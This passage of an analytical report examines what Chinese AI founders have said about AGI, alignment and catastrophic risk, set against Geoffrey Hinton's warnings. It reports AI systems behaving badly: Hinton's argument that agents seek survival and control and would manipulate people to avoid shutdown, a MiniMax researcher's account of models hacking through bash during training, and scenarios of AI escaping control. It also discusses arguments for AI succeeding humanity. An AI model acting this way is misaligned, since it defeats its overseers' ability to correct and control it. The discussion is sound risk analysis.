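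Yang came closest to raising the subject of catastrophe himself at the AGI-Next conference in January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's summary, his talk was mostly about making models more efficient, but he also quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

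Yang made the remark without an interviewer asking about risk. It is unclear from the summary what people were supposed to be afraid of, which could have been losing their jobs or extinction, so the remark falls just short of being about catastrophe. Still, Yang evidently knew that some people wanted AGI work to stop and thought they deserved an answer. The answer he chose came from a product his own company had trained, and it addressed what would be lost by stopping rather than how likely a disaster is.

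Two months later he spoke at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology conference in Beijing. 李 (2026), in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟*, reported Yang's first principle that building large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence. This closely resembles the box with a power cable he described in 2024. He now proposed making the conversion more efficient, partly through swarms of AI agents working together.

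That day he also spoke to a reporter for China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. Yang predicted that the main constraint might become how fast companies could build "token factories", data centres that produce AI output in bulk. He said the output of AI agents could in effect become equivalent to GDP, and the technology might multiply the economy several times over or even by orders of magnitude. The article contains nothing about how to keep such an economy under human control.

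Meanwhile, Yang changed his mind about open models. In February 2024 he told Tencent News that it would most likely be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open-source it, but that companies that were behind might do so. By March 2026 he was telling China Daily that open systems could ultimately dominate because more developers would build on them. He gave commercial reasons both times, and neither argument involved safety.

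Yang's plainest remark about catastrophe comes from a short video in 新浪财经's *杨植麟称AI是文明放大器，风险不能说不存在* (2026), posted on 29 November 2026. In it he calls AI an amplifier of human civilisation and an enormous lever. When the host asks whether it could then destroy human civilisation, Yang replies that one cannot say the risk does not exist (风险不能说不存在), and the caption ends in an ellipsis. The date of this remark is the least certain of any of his, because the post names neither the programme nor the recording date. The exchange may be considerably older than the post.

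### Unconcerned, or just polite?

Leaving the video aside, Yang did not clearly bring up catastrophe unprompted in any of these six interviews and talks. Six appearances are too few for that to prove much, so his exact words are better evidence.

Several of Yang's answers suggest that he was not very worried. He described self-improving AI in detail to Chinese technology readers and seems not to have noticed that it might alarm anyone. If he had been avoiding the subject of catastrophe, he would probably have been more guarded. He was also cheerful about ordinary dangers. Asked what he feared most about starting a company, he told Tencent News "not much" and said that one had to charge ahead without fear. His optimism about AGI seems to come from the same temperament.

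Other answers look more like polite avoidance. When Yang disagreed with LeCun about language models, he gave detailed technical reasons. He gave none against Hinton, although the question invited him to call the warnings exaggerated. He also replied that "preconditions" were missing without saying whether humanity needed protecting. He was in the middle of a funding round, which gave him an obvious motive for caution. When Overseas Unicorn asked whether a company should tell a story about AGI or about a hugely popular app, he said it "depends on the mindset of the investors". Although he then insisted that Moonshot wanted both for their own sake, his answer suggests that he considers what investors want to hear about AGI, and presumably also what they would rather not hear.

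The video suggests that Yang saw some danger, since he could have answered no. Together with the line about fear at AGI-Next, it suggests that he accepts the risk exists, considers it a poor reason to stop and does not regard it as his most pressing problem. This reading is tentative because it rests on one short answer and one summary.

Yang's answers would be easier to judge if an interviewer had pressed him. Tencent News presents its interview as a full transcript with light editing, and it contains no follow-up to any of his answers about safety. The interviewer moves from Hinton to how to stop models making things up, and from the protection of humanity to Moonshot's goals for 2024.

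## MiniMax: Yan Junjie's speech after Geoffrey Hinton's in Shanghai

Yang Zhilin commented on Geoffrey Hinton's warnings because an interviewer brought them up. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, encountered them more directly when his speech followed Hinton's on 26 July 2025, the opening day of WAIC, the annual AI conference in Shanghai.

### Hinton's argument

Hinton began with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes him as saying that agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people give them. They will also want more control, because control helps with those goals. Nobody has to program these wishes. For example, an agent can't book a flight after someone has switched it off, and access to more accounts will make the job easier.

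Hinton thought that if a sufficiently clever agent misbehaved, it would talk people out of switching it off. According to TMTPost, he compared those people to three-year-olds dealing with adults, and added that "manipulating a three-year-old is very easy".

He also compared advanced AI to a tiger cub kept as a pet. The owner can get rid of the cub or make sure that it never wants to kill anyone when it grows up. Hinton considered AI too useful to get rid of, so he proposed an international network of safety institutes to work on the second option. He argued that countries would not cooperate on cyberattacks because they use them against each other, but that no government wants AI to take over. He thought that governments might be able to share methods for making AI benevolent without revealing how to make it smarter.

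### "Everyone's AI"

Yan called his speech "Everyone's AI". In MiniMax's (2025) English transcript, he mentions Hinton once, as a designer of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks. Yan said he was then among the first doctoral students in China to focus on deep learning. He did not respond to Hinton's warning, probably because he had written the speech beforehand, but Hinton had been giving similar warnings for two years.

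Yan first argued that AI will keep getting stronger, and he saw no limit to this progress. He gave examples from MiniMax's products, such as a video of the toy Labubu that would once have taken up to two months to make and now took a day. He also pointed to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out in an environment with clear goals and learns from the results.

He then turned to AGI, which he said "will become a reality", though soon afterwards he said "if AGI is achieved". He gave no date or definition.

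He then gave three reasons why no single company would monopolise AI. Companies train their models towards different "alignment objectives", so different kinds of model will coexist. Advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one model to dominate. And open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are catching up with closed ones, although he conceded that closed models might still perform best.

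Falling costs supported the same conclusion. Yan did not expect the cost of training a single model to rise much, and he thought good experiments and ideas were narrowing the gap between companies with a lot of computing power and those with less. The cost of running a leading model had fallen tenfold in a year and might do so again within one or two years. TechNode's *MiniMax CEO predicts another 10x drop in AI inference costs* (2025) put the forecast in the context of a price war, in which custom projects that sold for more than 10 million yuan in 2023 were going for as little as 200,000.

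Yan concluded that no company would build AGI alone. It would be "built together with users", and it "should belong to all of us".

So Yan did name a danger, that too few people might own AI. The theme fit with a speech that morning in which Premier Li Qiang asked for AI to be accessible and beneficial to all and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (Geopolitechs, 2025). But Yan did not borrow it for the occasion, because MiniMax had already described its slogan, "Intelligence with Everyone", as "the only way to realize AGI" at a partner event in 2024. The theme also suited MiniMax because it was smaller than its main rivals and needed investors to believe that the leaders would not take the whole market.

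Yan used "alignment" to mean roughly a model's character. He listed reliability, emotional intelligence, imagination and creativity as objectives, and said that differences between models reflect the values of the organisations behind them. This is a reasonable use of the word, and it explains why one person might prefer a warm chatbot and another a precise one, but it has little to do with whether a model would let people switch it off.

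### Models that help build better models

Yan came closest to Hinton's subject when he described MiniMax's own work. He said that people can only learn and work so fast, but that AI has no such limits, and "as our models improve, they help us build even better models in return". He said AI supported or generated over 70 per cent of the company's code and 90 per cent of its data analysis.

The word "supported" makes the figures hard to interpret, because it covers even an engineer who writes most of a line and accepts an AI's suggestion for the end. Zhang (2025), who reported on both speeches for TMTPost, wrote that AI "generates" 70 per cent of the code, a stronger claim than the one in MiniMax's transcript.

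Even the stronger claim would imply only a modest speed-up. Suppose that engineers spend a third of their time writing code and that AI does 70 per cent of that work instantly. They would then finish a week's work in about 77 per cent of a week, making them about 30 per cent faster. The loop would become much more powerful if AI also decided which experiments to run.

Yan described this loop as a gain in efficiency and a change in how people work, and mentioned no risk from it. He came closest to discussing oversight when he said that AI now did the simple data labelling (marking examples for a model to learn from), which left people free for "high-level supervision and reasoning". He was describing a better use of staff, but safety researchers also want to keep this kind of supervision. MiniMax was far from crossing the first of the Beijing red lines, which forbids AI to improve itself without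 human approval, because its engineers still decided what to do with the code.

The loop also weakens Yan's case against monopoly. If better models help build better models, the company with the best model should pull further ahead. Yan could reply that open models give everyone tools nearly as good as the best, and that ideas leak quickly between companies. Both were true in 2025. But the reply fails if the leader keeps its strongest model for its own use.

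### Many owners and one uncontrollable system

Even if Yan is right that nobody will monopolise AI, Hinton's worry remains, because it concerns the relation between a capable system and the people in charge of it, and every owner has that problem. Neither an imaginative model nor a reliable one can do its work after someone has switched it off. If Hinton is right that the wish to survive follows from having almost any goal, giving models a variety of goals does not remove it.

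More systems may even increase the chance that something goes wrong. If each of ten systems had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the chances would not be independent, since companies copy each other's methods and mistakes. Competition may also push each company to spend less time on testing.

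The best argument for having many AI systems is that they could limit the damage if one escaped. If there were ten, the owners of the other nine could use them to detect and stop it, whereas a single system that ran everything would meet no resistance. The argument has some merit, since banks already use software to catch fraud by other software. But it works only if people can trust most of the nine, so somebody still has to solve the problem Hinton described. It is also weaker for open models, because the owner can't recall a faulty one.

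Hinton assumed that AI would have many owners. He intended his network of institutes for a world in which several rival countries each have powerful AI and all need to keep it under control. In August 2025 he suggested giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child, as *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"* (Zhang, 2025) reported. That proposal also concerns each system's goals and would be needed however many companies owned AI.

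Yan's concern still matters. A company with sole control of an obedient AGI could do great harm with it, and Hinton's remedy would not prevent that. The two men were talking about different dangers, and Yan did not discuss the one Hinton raised.

### What Yan had said before

A year earlier, at WAIC in July 2024, Yan used "alignment" in a different sense, to mean that a model makes few mistakes. Sun (2024) reported that he considered the error rate of large models the most critical issue, and saw better alignment, along with new network designs and more efficient training, as a way to bring it down to single digits within six months to a year. This sense is closer to safety than a model's character is, since an assistant that is often wrong can hurt people, but it does not cover a capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

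Neither this report nor the accounts of the 2025 speech contains a remark about catastrophe, so the speech counts as an unprompted AGI forecast under the scheme for sorting remarks. Two appearances, one known only from a news summary, are weak evidence of what Yan privately thought. MiniMax signed the Seoul Commitments and had to list its business risks in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, but these are company documents and don't show what a founder would say if asked. The Shanghai speech is better evidence because Yan spoke after Hinton and could easily have raised the subject in a sentence, even if only to disagree with him.

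### MiniMax's leaders and researchers in 2026

On 19 January 2026, ten days after MiniMax's shares began trading, Yan was one of nine speakers at the premier's symposium. Geopolitechs noted that only one other founder of a large-model company, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, had attended such a meeting before him. The official account does not record what Yan said.

The following week, Yan gave an interview to the state-run newspaper Global Times. In *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访*, 杨 asked where the next breakthrough in large models would come from. Yan said it would come from AI that does AI research, with autonomous exploration, self-directed learning and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. He said some people in the industry expected disruptive progress in 2027. This goes well beyond the loop in his Shanghai speech, because the AI would do the research as well as the coding. He did say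 that MiniMax's human experts checked the quality and direction of the data its AI tools produced. The questions ranged from the company's name to an investment bubble, and none was about safety.

Olive Song, who works on reinforcement learning at MiniMax, was more forthcoming than Yan had been when she was interviewed in English that month for The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone*. Asked about unexpected behaviour, Song said that during training "the model tries its best to hack a lot of things". It often used bash, a program that runs typed commands, and MiniMax's expert developers sometimes judged its actions there unsafe. Song later said that a model can't be allowed to "do some dangerous behaviors just to achieve the final goal", and that the team did a lot of alignment work to prevent this.

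This is a small, everyday version of what Hinton described, a system that takes steps nobody wanted because they help it reach its goal. Song's "alignment" is also closer to Hinton's concern than Yan's, since it means stopping a model from acting dangerously. But Song was talking about faults that developers can see and correct, so the remarks count as general safety language.

The interviewer also asked how MiniMax decides that a model is safe to publish. Song said the company had internal safety tests and ran larger ones a week or two before a launch. After the launch, Song said, people could do things with an open model that MiniMax could not control, and "I don't know how we fully handle that". Song mentioned laws and shared moral standards as a partial answer. Song was talking about a company losing control over its users, not about people losing control of an AI, but still frankly admitted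 a drawback of the openness that Yan had presented purely as a benefit.

People at MiniMax were vague about what would count as AGI. According to Yicai Global (2026), Yan said on an earnings call in March that he expected coding AI to develop from a tool into a colleague and even reach "L4-L5 intelligence", apparently the top of a five-level scale. Song had said that people would know the definition of AGI only when they achieved it.

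The lack of a definition became slightly awkward in July, when Yan gave up his salary until MiniMax achieves AGI. *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak* (Shen, 2026) reported that he described the company as committed to its mission despite "external noise". MiniMax was trying to raise up to $2 billion at the time, and *MiniMax raises $2bn as its CEO forgoes pay until AGI* (Dina, 2026) added that Yan had pledged 5 per cent of his shares to staff and open source. The salary pledge in principle rewards him for reaching AGI sooner, with no condition about safety, but a founder's shares matter far more than a salary, so the pledge is mainly a signal to investors and staff. A day later, Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote to his own staff that safety was one of the company's four priorities.

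In the autumn, Yan finally offered a test for AGI in an English interview on *Invest in Progress*, a podcast by Scottish Mortgage, an investment trust that owns MiniMax shares. He suggested that AGI will have arrived when new scientific theories and breakthroughs "mostly depend on AI", a standard closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. According to 字母榜, he also wanted agents to set their own goals during long tasks and check their own results. With such agents, people have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong, and Song's team had already seen models cheat on goals that people had set.

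In the same interview Yan promised to keep releasing open models "until AGI is achieved" (直到AGI实现). He may have meant that MiniMax would stop at that point, which would be a safeguard because nobody could download the most powerful model. But if he meant that MiniMax would release AGI itself, anyone could obtain a system capable of original science, including research on dangerous viruses. He favored openness because outside developers improve the models and find new uses for them, and because customers can keep their data on their own machines, but these reasons don't show which he meant.

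He was also less confident that followers would catch up. In December 2025 he had told the interviewer, Lawrence Burns, that Chinese models had reached about 95 per cent of the performance of the best American ones. Now he thought the last 5 per cent might be much harder than everything before it.

Burns manages money invested in MiniMax, so he had little reason to press Yan about disaster. But he ended by asking what the world would look like if the company achieved its goals, which gave Yan a chance to mention anything that might go wrong. Yan replied that AGI was too important to belong to one company, country or organisation, and that the people who use and develop the models should share in it. He had said much the same in Shanghai, so he does not seem to have adjusted his message for foreigners.

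## Baichuan: Wang Xiaochuan on AI as humanity's child

Of the five founders, only Wang Xiaochuan took his company out of the race to build general-purpose models. He made his boldest remarks about AGI afterward, comparing it to a child who is smarter than its parents. Parts of that idea date from when Baichuan was still competing.

### Raising money for a "Chinese OpenAI"

When Wang announced Baichuan in April 2023, the technology news site DoNews ran a headline about building a Chinese version of OpenAI. According to *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026), by the business column 达摩财经, Wang boasted that Baichuan would be one step behind OpenAI in ideals but three steps ahead in putting them to use. 白鲸实验室's *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* (2026) lists funding of $50 million initially, another $300 million in October 2023, and 5 billion yuan in July 2024, which valued the company at about 20 billion yuan. Alibaba,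 Tencent and Xiaomi all invested.

Wang gave a long interview in September 2024 to 腾讯新闻《潜望》, a Tencent News column, which published an edited excerpt. OpenAI had just released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. When the interviewer asked what he knew about OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, Wang brought up the board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. He said the board members were neither stupid nor bad, so outsiders must have missed something. He inferred that Altman had ranked safety below technical breakthroughs and did not much mind if some of them were unsafe. A week before the dismissal, Wang had heard that the researcher Noam Brown was telling friends about a breakthrough at OpenAI. From these two stories, he concluded that OpenAI had made progress in reinforcement learning.

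Wang was right about the technology. His explanation of the dismissal is more doubtful, because OpenAI announced in March 2024 that an outside law firm's review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety. Still, without being asked about risk, Wang assumed that sensible people might remove a chief executive over unsafe technology. He did not say what the danger was, so this counts as unprompted general safety language. He was more interested in what the danger revealed about a rival's research than in the danger itself.

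Later in the interview he said that developing large models amounts to "making people" (造人). He said it was unlike making calculators or cars because the models have language, can think and communicate, and learn from the knowledge and experience that humanity has left behind. The month before, according to the newsletter Turing Post, Baichuan had signed an agreement with Beijing Children's Hospital, and Wang predicted an AI paediatrician with the expertise of a chief physician within three years. He thought this would be equivalent to a million such doctors, enough to serve township clinics across China. When he talked about machines doing people's work, he meant filling a shortage of doctors. He did not discuss what would happen where there was no shortage, or whether the "people" he was making might want different things from their makers.

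Wang also predicted that models would solve problems by writing code, including problems in their own thinking. A machine might write a program, run it, generate a new neural network and even merge that network with the original model. Once this was done, he said, "AGI will be close". Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie were hoping for a similar kind of self-improvement and, like them, Wang did not mention who would approve each new network.

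### The turn to medicine

In March 2025, DoNews carried a report that Baichuan had stopped training new general-purpose models. In a letter to all staff that April, Wang wrote that the company had spread itself too thin and would concentrate on medical AI. Almost all of his co-founders objected, according to 白鲸实验室, but Wang had a veto. He cut the staff to fewer than 300. Ru Liyun, the last co-founder to leave, had wanted to bet on programming tools, where Anthropic and later Zhipu did very well.

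In November 2025 Wang said that he had wanted to do medicine in 2023, but investors preferred AGI. Earlier evidence supports him, though he had an obvious reason to say this once he had stopped trying to build a leading general model. He had gone into medicine and the life sciences after leaving Sogou in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. And in the September 2024 interview, while he was still trying to build such a model, he told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that the company "did not dare to mention medicine loudly" in 2023. He gave a slightly different reason then, saying that people had doubted medical AI was feasible and had asked about the business model and the ethics.

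None of this shows that Wang's interest in AGI was insincere. In 2024 he described medicine as a route to a larger goal, in which a model of intelligence would lead to a mathematical model of life. Baichuan could pursue both medicine and AGI as long as it had the money.

Since the turn, Baichuan's safety claims have mostly concerned false answers. DoNews reported a hallucination rate of 2.6 per cent for the medical model M3 Plus in January 2026 and 3.3 per cent for its successor, M4. This work matters because a wrong dose can kill a patient, but it is alignment in the everyday sense of getting a model to answer correctly.

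### From symbiosis to a new species

In December 2025 Wang predicted that AGI would arrive by 2030 and that people and machines would merge. The idea of a merger grew out of his earlier hope for a "symbiotic era", which Turing Post described in its late 2024 profile of Baichuan. In that era, AI would turn from a tool into a collaborator, and humans and AI would form a civilisation with shared intelligence.

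He went further on 4 February 2026, on the programme *Zhongguancun Dialogue · AI New Year's Eve*. He said that AGI is part of human civilisation, that parents are not afraid of a child who is cleverer than they are, and that he would accept AI as a species. Li (2026), in *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*, identifies the broadcaster as Yangshipin, which belongs to the state-run China Media Group. The remarks spread through news aggregators, which shorten what people say on air, so their gist is more certain than their wording.

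Wang did not mention death, extinction or loss of control in any of the three statements. His comparison of AI to a child therefore falls just short of a catastrophe remark under the rule applied to Yang Zhilin's line about fear and progress. It comes closer than Yang's line because Wang specifically said people should not fear an intelligence greater than their own. He said this to a Chinese audience on a state broadcaster's platform.

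### What a child inherits

Parents are usually right not to fear a clever child because they trust the child to care about them, or at least to share enough of their values not to harm them. If they had grounds to doubt this, the child's intelligence would make matters worse. So the comparison is reassuring only if AI inherits human values and shares human interests. Wang assumed it would, but people worry that it won't, and the purpose of alignment is to make sure it does.

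Wang's best evidence for inheritance, which he gave in 2024, is that models learn from what humanity has left behind. This is true and gives his claim some support. A library of human writing contains every common objection to lying and cruelty, and a model trained on it, unlike a chess program, can explain those objections better than many people can.

But a model can learn what people value without acting on those values. Like Wang, the historian Yuval Noah Harari started from the fact that AI learns from human culture, but he reached the opposite conclusion. Fortune China (2023) reported that he told a London audience AI would rapidly absorb all of human culture and then begin to produce its own. He called it an alien species that might end human rule. Harari was also guessing about the future, but his account illustrates how a machine could learn from people without coming to resemble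 them.

A child also gets much more from its parents than a library. It is born with a human brain, which evolution has equipped for affection, pain and shame, and it spends nearly two decades weaker than the adults around it and dependent on their goodwill. A language model has neither that brain nor that childhood. Geoffrey Hinton began his research on neural networks to find out how the brain learns. He told TMTPost that he "sort of failed" at this, and that today's AI came about as "a kind of side effect". According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a September 2026 essay on "alien minds" that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, and that it arises in a very different way from the human brain. He added that no laboratory has solved the problem of monitoring and aligning its most advanced forms. Growing an AI in this sense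 gives developers no reason to expect it to take after them as a child would.

Wang himself had explained why AI might inherit less from people over time. He told 腾讯新闻《潜望》 that a model trained only on existing text cannot think beyond that text, and that real intelligence has to. Reinforcement learning makes this possible, and he used a child to illustrate how. If an adult shows a child each step, the child learns quickly but does not know why the steps work. If the adult only says "right" or "wrong", the child has to find its own method. A system trained in the second way gets its method less from people and more from whatever earned approval. The further AI goes beyond human knowledge this way, the less reason there is to expect it to have human values.

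One of Baichuan's own experiments can be read as either reassuring or worrying. The company trained a model to write classical Chinese poetry, using a program to score its attempts on the number of characters, the pattern of tones and the rhyme. Wang said the model then began to write parallel lines, in which the words of one line match those of the next, without being taught to. However, earlier in the interview he had listed parallelism among the things the program checked, so the training may have rewarded it directly. He concluded that reinforcement learning can bring out abilities already latent in a model. Those abilities came from human poets, which supports his idea of inheritance. But the developers found out what the model had inherited only when it appeared, and human writing also contains plenty of fraud and revenge.

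Wang had the beginnings of a better answer when he pointed out that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Someone who could never find the way through a maze can still see whether a given path runs into a wall. If this held for everything AI does, people could supervise systems much cleverer than themselves. It holds for proofs and many diagnoses, but not for whether a system would accept correction outside tests, which Yang's scaling law for alignment also left open.

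Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts reverses the roles in Wang's comparison, with AI as the mother and humanity as the baby. The mother looks after the baby even though she is far more capable. Both comparisons rely on AI having affection for humans, but Hinton treats that affection as something researchers still have to work out how to build.

### Civilisation without the species

Wang's remarks can be defended on the view that the survival of civilisation matters much more than which species carries it on. This defence does not require AI to be obedient or even friendly. The idea is older than large language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued at WAIC in 2023 that people should plan for a succession to AI and not resist it.

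The argument is stronger than it may first appear. Everyone alive today will die, but few people regard this as the end of everything they care about, because others will carry on the science, the music and the arguments. It doesn't seem to matter whether those others have exactly our genes. Suppose people gradually altered their bodies over ten thousand years, until their descendants could no longer have children with anyone living now. Homo sapiens would be extinct, but if the descendants were happy, curious and kind to one another, it would be odd to call this a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts that agrees that the species is not what counts, and it is then hard to see why a successor should be ruled out for being made of silicon. Wang's forecast that people and machines will merge fits this argument well, because in a gradual merger there would be no moment when one replaced the other.

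However, the argument works only if the successor carries on what made civilisation worth having. A system could store every symphony and prove every theorem without caring about any of it, and possibly without being conscious. If nobody is there to enjoy the music, it is doubtful that anything of value has survived. Whether a successor would care about such things depends on how people build it, so the argument still requires alignment, perhaps of a more ambitious kind. Making a system obey is already hard, and this would also require making it a worthy successor.

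Even if AI were a worthy successor to humanity, that would not justify the harm it might do to the people it replaced. Children normally outlive their parents, but a child who kills its parents is a murderer, however well it uses what it inherits. Most fears about loss of control concern people who are alive now or soon will be. Wang can accept AI as a species on his own behalf, but eight billion other people have a stake in how that happens, and he did not suggest a way to ask them.

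Wang may have meant only that accepting AI as a species means living alongside it, as "symbiosis" suggests, without people disappearing. Even so, two species can live together on good terms only if the stronger one wants to, and people would have to make sure that AI wanted to before it became the stronger one.

### Did he speak more freely after leaving the race?

The dates fit the idea that leaving the AGI race freed Wang to speak. He spoke of "making people" in 2024, of merging with machines eight months after the staff letter, and of accepting AI as a species two months later. By then he was no longer asking anyone to pay for a general model, so his forecast of AGI by 2030 is easier to accept as sincere.

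But Wang's wording changed less than the dates suggest. "Making people" already included the idea of a humanlike being that inherits human knowledge, and the symbiotic era already included most of the merger. Only his acceptance of AI as a species and the accompanying dismissal of fear were clearly new. The occasion may explain these as well as the change of business does, because broad speculation suits a New Year's programme about AI better than a technical interview about o1. AI had also improved a great deal between the two, which gave everyone in the field more reason to talk about machines smarter than people.

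Wang still had commercial reasons to be careful. According to Turing Post, he said in January 2026 that Baichuan might consider going public in 2027, and a company that wants patients to trust an AI doctor gains nothing from frightening them. If leaving the race did make him speak more freely, it was about AI surpassing people, not about what could go wrong. His one known criticism of a developer for neglecting safety, the remark about Altman, dates from when Baichuan was still trying to catch up with OpenAI.

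## StepFun, DeepSeek and 01.AI

Jiang Daxin, the chief executive of StepFun, explained several times in 2024 and 2025 how he expected to reach AGI. He mentioned AI surpassing people only in passing, and no known remark of his addresses alignment or loss of control. Comparing him with the founders of DeepSeek and 01.AI, which also aim at AGI, gives some idea of whether this silence is unusual.

### Jiang's route to AGI

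Jiang worked on web search before large models. According to Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026), he earned his doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo, joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2007 and became chief scientist of Microsoft's search technology centre in Asia. After 16 years at an American company, he had probably come across the Western debate about AI risk.

Jiang's first step was to build larger models. At WAIC in July 2024, StepFun launched Step-2, a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Tech Edition's *The founder says Chinese AI can thrive with bigger models* reported his prediction that models would eventually have hundreds of trillions. Training a model a hundred times as large takes roughly ten thousand times as much computing if the training data grows in proportion. Jiang admitted that progress might slow because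 of shortages of data and skilled people and doubts about the return on investment.

The next stage was to add sight and sound. Jiang wanted a single model that could understand and generate images, because he thought a model trained on more than text could form an internal picture of the outside world. A model that can recognise a glass on the edge of a table and draw what happens when someone nudges it has presumably learned something about falling. According to Zhang (2025), Jiang said in May 2025 that combining image understanding and generation was crucial to a "world model", which would lead towards AGI and agents.

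Agents need to reason as well as perceive. At a StepFun event in February 2025, covered in Huanqiu's *智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*, Jiang called this reasoning "slow thinking". He demonstrated it with a finance agent that reads the news, works out which industries and shares it affects, and writes a report. He said StepFun now had models trained by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation.

He described the furthest stage at the Bund Summit in September 2025. GMT8 Press' *Intelligent entities will present three major development trends in the future* (2025) reported that he expected agents to work for longer, move from the digital world into the physical one, and progress from learning by experience to "self-evolution". He said that AI could not surpass human intelligence by relying only on human data, which was limited and biased, and that future agents would learn from their interactions with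 the environment.

Yang Zhilin, Tang Jie and Wang Xiaochuan all hoped for something similar, and Jiang's version raises the same problem of supervision. Moving into the physical world adds another problem, because a robot can break things that nobody can restore from a backup. Both are also ordinary engineering problems, so Jiang could have mentioned either without sounding alarmist. But he was speaking at an investment forum, where the audience had presumably come to hear about opportunities. The remark counts as an unprompted AGI forecast.

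### The search for anything on control

When Jiang said "We have no fear" in the May 2025 interview, he was talking about competition and StepFun's coming models, not the danger of AI. He added that the path to AGI was clearer than ever.

StepFun's new leadership has added little about AGI risk. Yin Qi became chairman in January 2026, joining Jiang, chief scientist Zhang Xiangyu and chief technology officer Zhu Yibo on the core management team (Gasgoo, *Yin Qi Appointed Chairman of StepFun*). In Chinese interviews over the following days, collected by Tech Buzz China (2026), Yin called combining AI with physical space "a necessary path toward ultimate AGI". He also said that experience makes people "more cautious" (审慎), but he meant that they stop underestimating how difficult things are.

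The search found no statements from Jiang, Yin, Zhang Xiangyu or Zhu Yibo about losing control of AI, or about alignment in either sense. It covered press reports on Jiang's WAIC talk, the February event, the May interview and the Bund Summit, as well as the announcement of the new team and the 2026 profiles of Jiang and Yin. Most of these sources are short news reports, not full transcripts.

### Never asked, or asked and declined?

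When Tencent News asked Yang Zhilin how he would protect humanity, he called the question premature. His answer is evasive but still informative. There is no sign that anyone asked Jiang a similar question.

As a rough illustration, suppose that half of all founders talk openly about catastrophe whenever a reporter asks, and the other half never do. Suppose also that reporters ask at one appearance in five and print the answer half the time. An open founder then has a one in ten chance of a printed remark from each appearance, and about a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) of having none after four. A founder who never talks about catastrophe is certain to have none. Finding no printed remark after four appearances therefore raises the probability that a founder never talks about catastrophe from 50 per cent to only about 60 per cent (1 ÷ 1.66).

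If a reporter does ask, and prints that the founder declined to answer, the chance that the founder is the silent kind rises to about 91 per cent (1 ÷ 1.1), even if open founders refuse one time in ten. These inputs are invented, but under most plausible values one printed refusal would be stronger evidence than four blank reports.

Founders also have some influence over what reporters ask. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* describes Chinese AI founders as tending to avoid the media and focus on building models. A founder who gives few interviews, or gives them only at product launches, will rarely be asked about extinction. Even so, never having been asked is weak evidence that Jiang avoided the subject, and weaker evidence that he was not worried.

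### DeepSeek: a founder's silence and a researcher's warning

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, rarely speaks in public. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* mentions two interviews he gave to the Chinese outlet Waves, in 2023 and 2024. In the first, Liang said he was pursuing AGI mainly out of curiosity. In the second, he said he expected AGI within his lifetime, perhaps in two, five or ten years. Neither interview is known for a warning about jobs, misuse or loss of control.

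DeepSeek's warning came from a senior researcher, Chen Deli, whom Liang sent to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Six well-known Hangzhou startups appeared together there, and the other five sent their founders. According to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025), Chen expected a "honeymoon period" of three to five years in which people and AI achieve more together. He said companies should act as "evangelists" during this period and make the technology available to everyone. In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace some workers, and companies should act as "whistle-blowers" who tell society which jobs and skills are losing their value. In ten to twenty years, AI might replace so many workers that the social order became unstable. Companies would then have to be "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild society.

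Chen also thought earlier industrial revolutions were a poor guide to AI, because people then invented tools and supplied the intelligence themselves, whereas AI can become an independent intelligence and may surpass human intelligence. He thought it might therefore destroy jobs without creating enough new ones. *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* quotes him as saying he was "extremely positive about the technology" but negative about its possible effect on society.

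The risks Chen named were unemployment and social disorder. His premise could also support a worry about loss of control, because an independent intelligence that surpasses ours might refuse to be corrected. "Guardians" of human safety could cover more than the risks he named, but he did not say what threat they would guard against, so this is general safety language. It counts as unprompted unless the moderator, Wang Jian, had asked about risk.

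His schedule has a weakness even if unemployment is the only danger. The company that has to warn about job losses also sells the AI that replaces the workers, so it will be under the most pressure to keep quiet just as the warning becomes urgent. The schedule would be worse for loss of control, because developers need to test their methods of control before they build a system that could escape them.

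Liang's own views came out in July 2026, when minutes of a four-hour meeting with investors leaked. OODA Loop dates the meeting to 20 May. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text when it began to circulate, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) refers to comments "widely attributed" to him. The article reports that DeepSeek suspended a funding round within days, which makes a complete fabrication less likely.

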